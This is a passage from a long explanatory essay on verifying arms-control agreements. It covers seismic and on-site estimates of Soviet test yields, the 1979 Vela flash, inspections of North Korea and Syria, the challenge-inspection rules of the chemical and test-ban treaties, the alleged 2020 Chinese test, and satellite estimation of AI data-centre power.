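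| Correction subtracted from mb | Yield at magnitude 6.1 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 630 |
| 0.2 | 265 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 175 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 130 | 175 |

Each additional 0.1 in the correction lowers the estimated yield by a quarter. According to Evernden and Marsh, studies from inside the Defense Department had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s, but the government did not accept it until 1977. They say it then chose a correction of 0.2 without giving its reasons, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk. Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, had published some of the earliest work on the bias and was defending his own findings. But the Office of Technology Assessment also records that government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction over the following decade, and that officials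 raised it several times.

Surface waves offered a check. They travel near the surface and largely bypass the hot rock beneath Nevada, so one formula fits explosions in hard rock almost anywhere:

log Y = 0.762 Ms − 1

Evernden and Marsh applied both formulas to 33 Soviet tests. Without any correction, the yields from P-waves were three to four times as large as those from surface waves. A correction of about 0.35 made the two agree at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Arctic site, and a correction of 0.45 did so at Semipalatinsk. A separate method, based on P-wave travel times through the rock, also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. The surface-wave yields could also be disputed, because an explosion can release stress already stored in the rock and so distort the surface waves.

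### The charge of Soviet violations

Those who accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit could point to a rise in the magnitude of its tests. The largest tests at Semipalatinsk reached about 5.8 in the first two years after the limit took effect in March 1976, and the maximum then rose to about 6.2. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as established, and in March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

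If the Soviet Union had been testing right up to the limit in 1976 and 1977, its later, larger tests must have exceeded it, but nobody outside the country knew whether the earlier tests had reached the limit. Other analysts thought the Soviet government might have moved its high-yield tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya, where it had conducted its largest tests before the treaty.

Part of the disagreement was about ordinary measurement error. American officials commonly described their yield estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lay between half the estimate and double it. If a state fired many tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, random error would push about half of the estimates over it. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200 since 1974, that could come out above 150 kilotons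 depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit.

The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986, using a correction of 0.35. Their estimates from P-waves alone ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. When they included surface waves, where available, the average fell to 150 and the highest estimate, for a test in December 1981, fell to 161. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, concluded from statistical studies that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

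Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh obtained an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest Semipalatinsk tests they studied, which was above the 150-kiloton limit. The error was 5 to 10 kilotons if the formula was right. They expected some detail of the local rock to explain the excess but had not shown that it did. They also said that testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would have brought no technical advantage. The evidence was therefore strong against yields of twice the limit but much weaker against a small excess.

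Evernden and Marsh also looked for non-seismic evidence. According to a press account of secret CIA estimates, several Soviet missiles deployed between 1973 and 1976 carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, five large Novaya Zemlya tests from before the treaty had yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 lowered the yields to 400 to 500 kilotons, as one would expect if Soviet engineers had tested the new warheads at full power. The argument depends on that assumption, but an error in reading P-waves could not have produced the CIA's figures. The right corrections also lowered Evernden and Marsh's estimate of the combined yield of all Soviet underground tests from 59 megatons, without any correction, to 19 megatons.

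More seismometers would not have settled the matter. Random errors shrink when analysts combine independent measurements, so three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5. But a wrong correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, and averaging does not remove the error. Fixing this required measuring an explosion at the Soviet site by some other means and comparing the result with the distant readings. The treaty's protocol called for the two sides to exchange the yields of two calibration explosions from each geologically distinct testing area. But the protocol would take effect only on ratification, which the Senate withheld partly because it doubted that Soviet yields could be measured well enough. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

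### Measuring the explosion on site

The Reagan administration wanted American technicians to measure every Soviet test above 50 kilotons from beside the shaft. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, measures how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock. Before the test, the technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable down it. When the bomb explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it at a point that moves up towards the surface. Instruments above ground record the length of cable still intact at each instant, and the technicians use it to work out how far the shock wave has travelled.

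A larger bomb drives the wave faster. The Los Alamos formula, which American scientists used to convert distance into yield, is

R = 6.29 × Y^(1/3) × (t ÷ Y^(1/3))^0.475

where R is the radius of the shock wave in metres and t is the time since detonation in milliseconds. One millisecond after a 150-kiloton explosion the radius is about 15 metres, and after a 300-kiloton explosion it is about 17. Because a doubled yield moves the wave only two metres further, a mistake of one metre in the distance between the holes changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

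CORRTEX's claimed accuracy was a factor of 1.3, or roughly 115 to 195 kilotons for a test measured at 150. The Office of Technology Assessment thought distant seismometers could do equally well once the site had been calibrated, and put their accuracy without calibration at a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. It favoured using CORRTEX for a few calibration shots and seismometers after that. A cable beside a declared test also cannot detect a secret test elsewhere. CORRTEX itself depended on calibration, because its formula came from rocks that American scientists had tested, almost all of them in Nevada.

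Private scientists reached the Soviet site first, under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They set up seismic stations around the site and recorded chemical explosions of known size. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to measure each other's nuclear tests in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the purpose was to let experts from each side judge the accuracy of the other's methods.

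The joint tests required a good deal of access. By June 1988 the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*, and six Soviet scientists had been in Nevada during three earlier American tests. The first joint explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August, with Soviet specialists there to measure it, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The second followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. That day the White House, which was promoting CORRTEX as its preferred method, declared in a statement also held by the Reagan Library that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use.

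The experiment did show that each side could measure a yield at the other's test site and that both would tolerate the visitors. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in December 1990, with a new protocol that provided for on-site measurement. The experiment also let seismologists check their distant readings against an explosion in Kazakhstan that outsiders had measured directly.

One explosion could not calibrate the whole site. Ringdal (1989) compared Norwegian recordings with yields that Soviet scientists had released, and found that the relation between mb and yield differed between the north-eastern and south-western parts of the main testing area. He also found that a surface wave known as Lg could potentially give very accurate yields from Norway when it was strong enough. More recently, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* presented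 a new magnitude formula for Semipalatinsk that closely fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s. Both comparisons depend on the Soviet Union or Russia having reported yields honestly, though it would be hard to invent yields that agreed with foreign recordings Moscow did not control.

North Korea has never allowed such a measurement, and the old problem persists there. Patton and Randall (2014) noted in *On the Transportability of Ms Versus Yield Relationships* that a surface-wave formula from Nevada gives North Korean tests about twice the yield that P-waves do.

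### The double flash of 22 September 1979

Seismologists had many explosions at Semipalatinsk to compare, and they knew where each had taken place. American analysts had neither advantage on 22 September 1979, when the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a very short flash, dims as the shock wave briefly hides the fireball, then produces a longer flash as the fireball shines through again. Two optical sensors on the satellite recorded both peaks.

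They could not show exactly where the light came from. In notes published by the Wilson Center (2019), a member of the White House panel that later studied the event explained that analysts inferred the location from the fact that no other satellite reported a flash. The source therefore had to lie in the region that only Vela 6911 could see, which included the whole South Atlantic.

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser and a seismologist who had gone to Moscow with Harriman in 1963, assembled a panel of outside scientists under Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency. The panel concentrated on a discrepancy between the satellite's two sensors. Their readings of the second flash did not match as they should have if both were recording one distant explosion, whereas something close to the satellite could appear brighter to one sensor than to the other. In mid-1980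 the panel concluded that a small meteoroid had more probably struck the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight, as *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) recounts. The podcast Skeptoid adds that the lack of supporting evidence from other instruments also troubled the panel.

Doubts about the instrument were reasonable. Press had called Alan Berman, then research director of the Naval Research Laboratory, to the White House for advice. In *The VELA Incident*, Berman (2019) called the satellite "aging", though he also thought it had detected what looked like a nuclear explosion.

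A panel of scientists sponsored by the CIA had reached the opposite conclusion, that the flash was probably a nuclear test, in a report that the National Security Archive (2016) published. After more evidence emerged in 1980, a senior intelligence official dismissed the White House study as a "whitewash" shaped by political considerations. That charge is about the White House panel's motives and is not evidence about whether the sensors' readings matched.

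Wright and De Geer re-examined the signal using declassified documents and newer research on space dust and high-speed impacts, and found it consistent with a nuclear explosion. *The Vela Incident*, a recent overview, notes their objection that the White House panel had never offered a model of how a meteoroid would produce the double flash. Their finding strengthens the case that the signal came from a nuclear test, but a single event is a poor basis for estimating how often an impact or a fault could imitate the pattern.

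American agencies never agreed on what caused the 1979 flash, according to *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr's report on a 2019 conference of former officials. Suspicion has fallen mainly on Israel and South Africa, but no government has admitted a test. The 1963 treaty gave nobody a right to inspect, and inspectors would have had to search an ocean. The American and Soviet governments could resolve a disputed reading at Semipalatinsk by setting off another bomb and measuring it together, but this was impossible for the flash because nobody knew where it had happened or who had caused it.

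## Inspection on demand and its record, 1990–2026

Unlike the 1963 treaty, three other agreements provide for inspection on suspicion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, can ask for a special inspection. North Korea refused one in 1993. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of one another, but there is no public record of any state doing so. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has yet to take effect, lets a member request an inspection after a suspicious event.

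### North Korea's plutonium

Almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check the declaration. Routine inspections go to agreed points at declared sites. The standard agreement also allows a special inspection if the agency considers the state's information and explanations insufficient for it to do its job. The state still has to agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, can call the access essential and urgent and can report the state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force the state to let inspectors in.

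The clause attracted little attention until after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while passing its routine inspections. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared places. Romania's new government invited one that year to expose plutonium work done under the previous government. North Korea was the first state to oppose a special inspection.

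North Korea's agreement with the agency took effect in April 1992. The following month, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, extracting about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant for traces. The isotopes in these samples contradicted the declaration in two ways.

One contradiction concerned dates. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separating the plutonium chemically removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. The time since separation, in years, is therefore

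t = (14.3 ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + A)

where A is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241. A ratio of 0.05 means that the separation took place about one year earlier, 0.10 means two years and 0.16 means three. A single operation in 1990 should have given a single date. The samples pointed to work in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The other contradiction concerned the mix of plutonium isotopes, which depends on how long the fuel has spent in the reactor. Plutonium and the waste left over from separating it should have the same mix, but at Yongbyon they did not. North Korea therefore had both plutonium and waste that the inspectors had not seen. The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or to the several kilograms that a bomb requires.

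The agency could have answered that question by examining the missing waste. American satellite images showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had apparently tried to disguise with earth and newly planted trees. North Korea said both were military sites unconnected to the nuclear programme. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, requested a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused. The Board saw the images later that month and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice.

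In April the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and the two sites stayed closed to inspectors.

The best remaining evidence was in the reactor's fuel rods, which held a record of how long each had been there. That record would have shown whether North Korea had secretly replaced part of the core and extracted plutonium from the old rods. In May and June 1994 the operators unloaded the core without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed, and the agency said it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. An agreement with the United States that October froze the reactor and put off the questions about the past for years. Those questions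 were still open when the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test proved that it had enough plutonium for a bomb by then, but not how much it had hidden in 1992 or what was in the two stores.

### Nineteen years at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new structure there. The United States waited until April 2008 to give the IAEA its intelligence that the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Inspectors visited in June, more than nine months after the bombing.

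The samples inspectors took on that visit contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from the Israeli missiles, which the agency thought improbable. Syria maintained that the building had been a military site unrelated to nuclear work. It refused a second visit and any access to three other places that the agency suspected were connected with the site.

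The agency never formally demanded a special inspection in Syria, although American diplomats urged it to consider one. In May 2011 it reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor, based on satellite images, Syria's attempts to buy equipment and the 2008 samples. The Board then found Syria in breach of its agreement by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

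In 1997, partly in response to Iraq and North Korea, the Board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. But each state decides whether to join, and Syria had not.

In 2024 the agency took samples at the three related locations. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some of the particles were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making fuel. In December 2024 rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, whose government had hidden this evidence. His successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, gave the agency unrestricted access after a meeting in Damascus in June 2025.

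On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the agency about a site the country had never declared. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there as fuel rods, according to an Associated Press account of the agency's confidential report (*UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, Hindustan Times). On 29 August they also saw the newly excavated cooling system at Dair Alzour and confirmed that it was consistent with a reactor. The report, sent to member states on 1 September, establishes that Assad's government had failed to declare the unfinished reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and the fuel store. The agency said it had been able to "clarify and resolve" its questions (Al-Monitor, 2026).

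These findings support the agency's 2011 judgment, which rested on one visit and a great deal of remote evidence. Access mostly added detail that no outsider could have supplied. The agency learned of the fuel store from Syria's own letter, and a right to inspect any site would not have helped unless the agency had known which site to name.

Even full access did not settle the question of intent. Rafael Grossi, the agency's current director general, said that the reactor was nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons, as Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports. But he said there was no proof that the programme had a specifically military purpose, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *МААЕ*. Syria was still in breach, because it had to declare the reactor whatever its purpose.

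### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives inspectors the strongest claim to enter. A host may not refuse a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the team. The inspection request must set out the information behind the suspicion, but the convention does not restrict the source of that information.

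The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three quarters of all its members, or 31, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Diplomats call this a "red light" rule because the inspection goes ahead unless the Council halts it. A government that abstains, or cannot get instructions from its capital in time, in effect votes for the inspection.

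The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on the exact boundary. Inspectors may therefore wait 108 hours after landing, or five days after the first notice, before they go inside. Because a good deal of equipment can be moved in five days, the host must start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the team lands, and inspectors then watch the exits. They can check departing trucks, but not people or private cars. Once inside, the inspectors have 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

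Managed access came out of the negotiations on this clause. In 1984 the United States proposed very broad inspections at short notice, and over the following years Western defence ministries began to worry about what foreign inspectors would see in their own laboratories and bases. The British government ran practice inspections at its own military sites, some of them highly sensitive, and concluded that a host could protect most of its secrets and still show that it had no chemical weapons there. The United States gave up its demand for inspection "anywhere, anytime" in 1991, and negotiators wrote managed access into the convention.

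Under these rules a host may cover equipment, lock away papers and log off computers. It may let inspectors enter only a share of the buildings, which they pick at random. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. This protects other secrets because a test that shows only whether a nerve agent is present reveals almost nothing about a missile in the same building. A host that closes off an area must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in some other way.

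Yet there is no public record of a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. The United States has repeatedly accused other members of keeping undeclared chemical weapons programmes but has not demanded one. One reason is that members have milder options, such as putting formal questions to one another. In October 2021, 45 states did this to Russia over the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with questions of its own, and none of the 45 went on to ask for an inspection.

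A demand is also risky for the state that makes it. The request may expose an intelligence source, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. A search that finds nothing helps the accused state, guilty or innocent. Suppose the accuser thinks there is a 20% chance of a violation at a site, and inspectors would find a real one 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance is still about 9%, but most governments would treat the accused as cleared. Every year without a request also makes the first one look more hostile.

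Syria offers little support for the possibility that the clause deters violations without anyone using it. Assad's government joined the convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus, and OPCW staff spent the next decade questioning gaps in its declaration, but no member demanded a challenge inspection. Most of the recent progress came after the government fell. OPCW staff have visited 20 locations since March 2025 and gathered 19 samples and roughly 6,000 documents (OPCW, 2026). The new authorities then handed over another 50,000 pages. At least two of the locations may be ones Syria should have declared.

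### The test ban treaty's clause

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) uses the opposite voting rule. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's planned 51 members vote for it, so 22 governments can block a request by opposing it, abstaining or staying away. The United States and its allies had wanted a red light rule like the chemical convention's. China wanted a green light rule with a high threshold, and the figure of 30 was a late concession to China.

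The treaty also limits the evidence for a request to data from its own monitoring network, "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or both. A state must have gathered its own information in line with international law. A satellite image or a seismic record would qualify. The treaty does not include defectors' accounts as a basis for a request, though a government could still consider one when deciding how to vote.

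The timetable is nearly as fast as the chemical treaty's. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself. The Council must vote within 96 hours of the request, and the team must reach the country within six days of the request. No country has to accept two inspections at the same time. The treaty's protocol limits the search to a single area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 km across in any direction. That is five times the 200 square kilometres in the Soviet proposal of 1960, but a circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of only about 18 km. Within the area, managed access lets the host restrict entry to sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total.

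Once inspectors are at work, the voting rule reverses. They report on their progress within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to end it. It can last 60 days, and a majority can extend it by up to 70 more. Drilling, which might produce the strongest evidence, needs a separate majority vote.

Inspectors need to arrive quickly because some of the evidence decays. An underground nuclear explosion leaves radioactive gases that can seep up through cracks in the rock. Half of the xenon-133 decays in about five days, and half of the argon-37 in 35. If inspectors arrived six days after an explosion, about 45% of the xenon and 89% of the argon would remain. After 130 days, almost none of the xenon and about 8% of the argon would remain. Other traces stay in the melted rock around the explosion for decades, but inspectors would have to drill in the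 right place to reach them.

None of this is available yet, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and 35 have. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from a German foreign policy institute, lists the other nine. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network is still nearly complete, with 307 of 337 planned facilities operating. Signatories can therefore see a suspicious event in the shared data, but they have no right under the treaty to visit the place where it happened.

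### The Kara Sea, 1997

The first serious test of this arrangement came on 16 August 1997, when seismometers recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near the Russian test site at Novaya Zemlya. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site that month. US officials suspected a nuclear test and asked Moscow for an explanation, and newspapers soon reported the story. Russia replied that the event was an earthquake.

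Closer study of the seismic records put the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the test site. Seismologists also found a smaller event in the same area about four hours later, which looked like an aftershock. In early November the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), after consulting outside experts, concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site.

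Remote data cleared Russia in this case, but the US government took eleven weeks to say so publicly. Under the treaty, the Council would have had to vote within four days of a request. A government that asked for an inspection in August might well have drawn the search area around the test site. Inspectors would have found no sign of a nuclear explosion there and been too far away to explain the tremor. The treaty's deadlines run from the request, not the event, so a government could have waited for a more accurate location of the tremor, but the gases that inspectors look for would have kept decaying in the meantime.

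### The tremor of 22 June 2020

Nearly six years passed between the next disputed event and the public accusation. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He alleged that China had concealed its testing by decoupling, which means muffling the explosion in a large cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

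The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, replied twice. On the day of the speech, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) reported that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this to rebut the accusation in an interview published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). In a second statement, on 17 February, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 GMT on the day of the alleged test. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so nobody could determine their cause with confidence from its data alone.

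The two statements are compatible, but the first gave China less support than its ambassador claimed. A network that cannot identify explosions below 500 tonnes will usually find nothing consistent with a small test, even if one took place.

American officials were more confident, but not consistently. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the event's magnitude at 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km away, recorded it. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Later, in Geneva, he called it "a probable explosion", according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

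SWP gives the American yield estimate as 10 tons of TNT, assuming that China did not muffle the explosion. The East Kazakhstan formula in the previous section gives a similar yield of about 6 tonnes at magnitude 2.75 (log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.77 = −2.21), although this magnitude is far below those of the explosions the formula normally describes. Companies set off larger blasts than this in ordinary mines.

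If China did use a cavity, the same tremor could have come from an explosion of 200 to 400 tons. Liang cites a National Academies estimate that a cavity in hard rock, like the rock at the Lop Nur test site, would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. SWP argues that a blast that large would exceed the non-nuclear experiments that weapons laboratories carry out, and that it therefore strongly suggests a nuclear explosion. But the seismic record does not establish that there was a cavity, and without one, the size of the event is no evidence of a nuclear test.

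SWP also suggests that the second signal was the cavity collapsing. A cavity collapses where the explosion took place, but the CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 59 km apart. This distance counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because the locations of such weak events are uncertain.

Other specialists reached no conclusion. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the event had strong compressional waves (P-waves) compared with its shear waves, as explosions often do. It warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found nothing conclusive in satellite images either.

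Small tremors are also common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) searched three days of the network's data for signals resembling those of known events nearby. His automatic method found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, in a wide area that includes Lop Nur. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst has checked them individually, but ten a day would mean some 3,600 a year. This is the same base rate problem that arose in the test ban talks, but with events too small for the negotiators of 1958 to have measured from abroad.

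If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have requested an inspection using the network's recordings and its own technical data. It would have needed to win 30 votes with evidence that the CTBTO and NORSAR considered insufficient to identify the event. A single inspection could not have covered both of the CTBTO's locations, which are further apart than the 50 km limit allows. Inspecting them in turn would have taken two requests.

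The delay would have been a greater obstacle. By February 2026 more than 2,000 days had passed since the tremor, so none of the short-lived gases would have remained. Inspectors could still have looked for tunnels, drilled shafts and a cavity, but China has built openly at Lop Nur since 2020, and tunnels dug after the tremor would not show what caused it. Drilling could have found long-lived traces, but only if inspectors had known where to drill.

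Better calibration might help with the next event. *US says it conducted experiment* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests.

### Votes, deadlines and refusals

The three rights differ most in what happens when governments are undecided.

| | IAEA special inspection | Chemical challenge inspection | Test ban inspection |
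|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The agency | Any member state | Any member state |
| What decides | The host must agree; the Board can press it | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members object | Goes ahead only if 30 of 51 Council members approve |
| Deadline for access | None fixed | Inside the site within five days of notice | In the country within six days of the request |
| Record | North Korea refused in 1993; the agency never demanded one in Syria | No known request | Not in force |

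The Board's vote on Syria in 2011 shows how much the voting rule can matter. Only 17 of its 35 members supported the finding, 6 opposed it and most of the others abstained. If a test ban council split in the same proportions, a request for an inspection would get about 25 votes and fail. If the chemical council did so, about 7 members would object, far short of the 31 needed to stop an inspection, and it would go ahead. The Syria vote was on a finding, and governments might vote differently on sending a team. But governments often abstain to avoid offending either side, and abstentions make an inspection less likely under the test ban rule and more likely under the chemical one.

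The red light rule also has a drawback, because a state can use it to look inside a rival's installations on thin evidence, and the Council has only half a day to recognise an abusive request. Managed access limits what the state could learn from such a request.

Managed access also affects how strongly a refusal suggests a violation. The odds rule for alarms applies to refusals too, and the likelihood ratio is the share of violators that would refuse divided by the share of innocent states that would. Suppose the prior chance of a violation is 20% and 90% of violators would refuse. If 60% of innocent states would also refuse, because inspectors could see all their military secrets, a refusal raises the chance only to 27%. If managed access protects those secrets and only 10% of innocent states would still refuse, a refusal raises it to 69%.

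The historical cases do not provide real values for these shares. Syria refused, and it had been hiding a reactor. North Korea had made a false declaration before it refused anything, and its refusal added little to the existing isotope evidence. Iraq is the main counterexample. It obstructed UN inspectors for much of the 1990s, and many governments concluded that it still had chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and judged that Iraq had destroyed them in 1991. They thought Saddam Hussein had kept up the ambiguity partly to deter Iran.

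China has not refused an inspection of Lop Nur, because nobody has had a legal right to carry one out. SWP notes that China and Russia turned down an American invitation to visit the Nevada test site, and it treats China's failure to offer a convincing alternative explanation for the tremor as a reason to take the accusation seriously. But declining to visit Nevada is weak evidence about Lop Nur, and if China conducted no test on 22 June 2020, its government might not know what caused the magnitude 2.75 tremor either.

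## Seeing data centres from orbit and from the grid, 2023–2026

A data centre stays in one place for years, and a large one needs power and cooling equipment that outsiders can photograph. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify limits on AI training based on this physical footprint. He argued that large runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres, so governments could enforce a limit by tracking the chips and checking what they had computed.

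Wasil and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 by listing ten verification methods, five of which need no permission from the suspected state. They considered infrared imaging especially promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask. They also expected energy readings to give a reasonable estimate of the computation performed, though perhaps only accurate enough to catch large violations. They listed ways to evade detection, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water or placing the data centre inside a power plant.

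These were expectations, and there was little public evidence to test them. Late in 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. Since November 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI has published estimates for individual sites, most of them in the United States. By the end of November 2026 its estimates covered 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) for computing equipment.

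### Buildings, substations and turbines

Ordinary satellite photographs are best at showing construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that analysts can recognise the main parts of a large site when each pixel covers 50 cm or less. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Sharper commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and cloud can delay any of them.

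Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In China and the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be inside a building.

A verifier could use dated satellite images to check a declared construction date within weeks, without visiting the site. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork neared completion only around August. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

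Images can also support a rough estimate of power supply. At Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later announced that amount. The estimate worked because there was a substation of known capacity nearby for comparison.

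In April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus. The company had permits for 15, according to the Federation. A foreign government would have needed permission to fly there, but satellites can also resolve turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

### Counting fans

Epoch AI estimates a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the operator has to install enough cooling for the computers inside. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

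IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT (information technology) power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information.

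One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons per minute, which gives about 212 MW.

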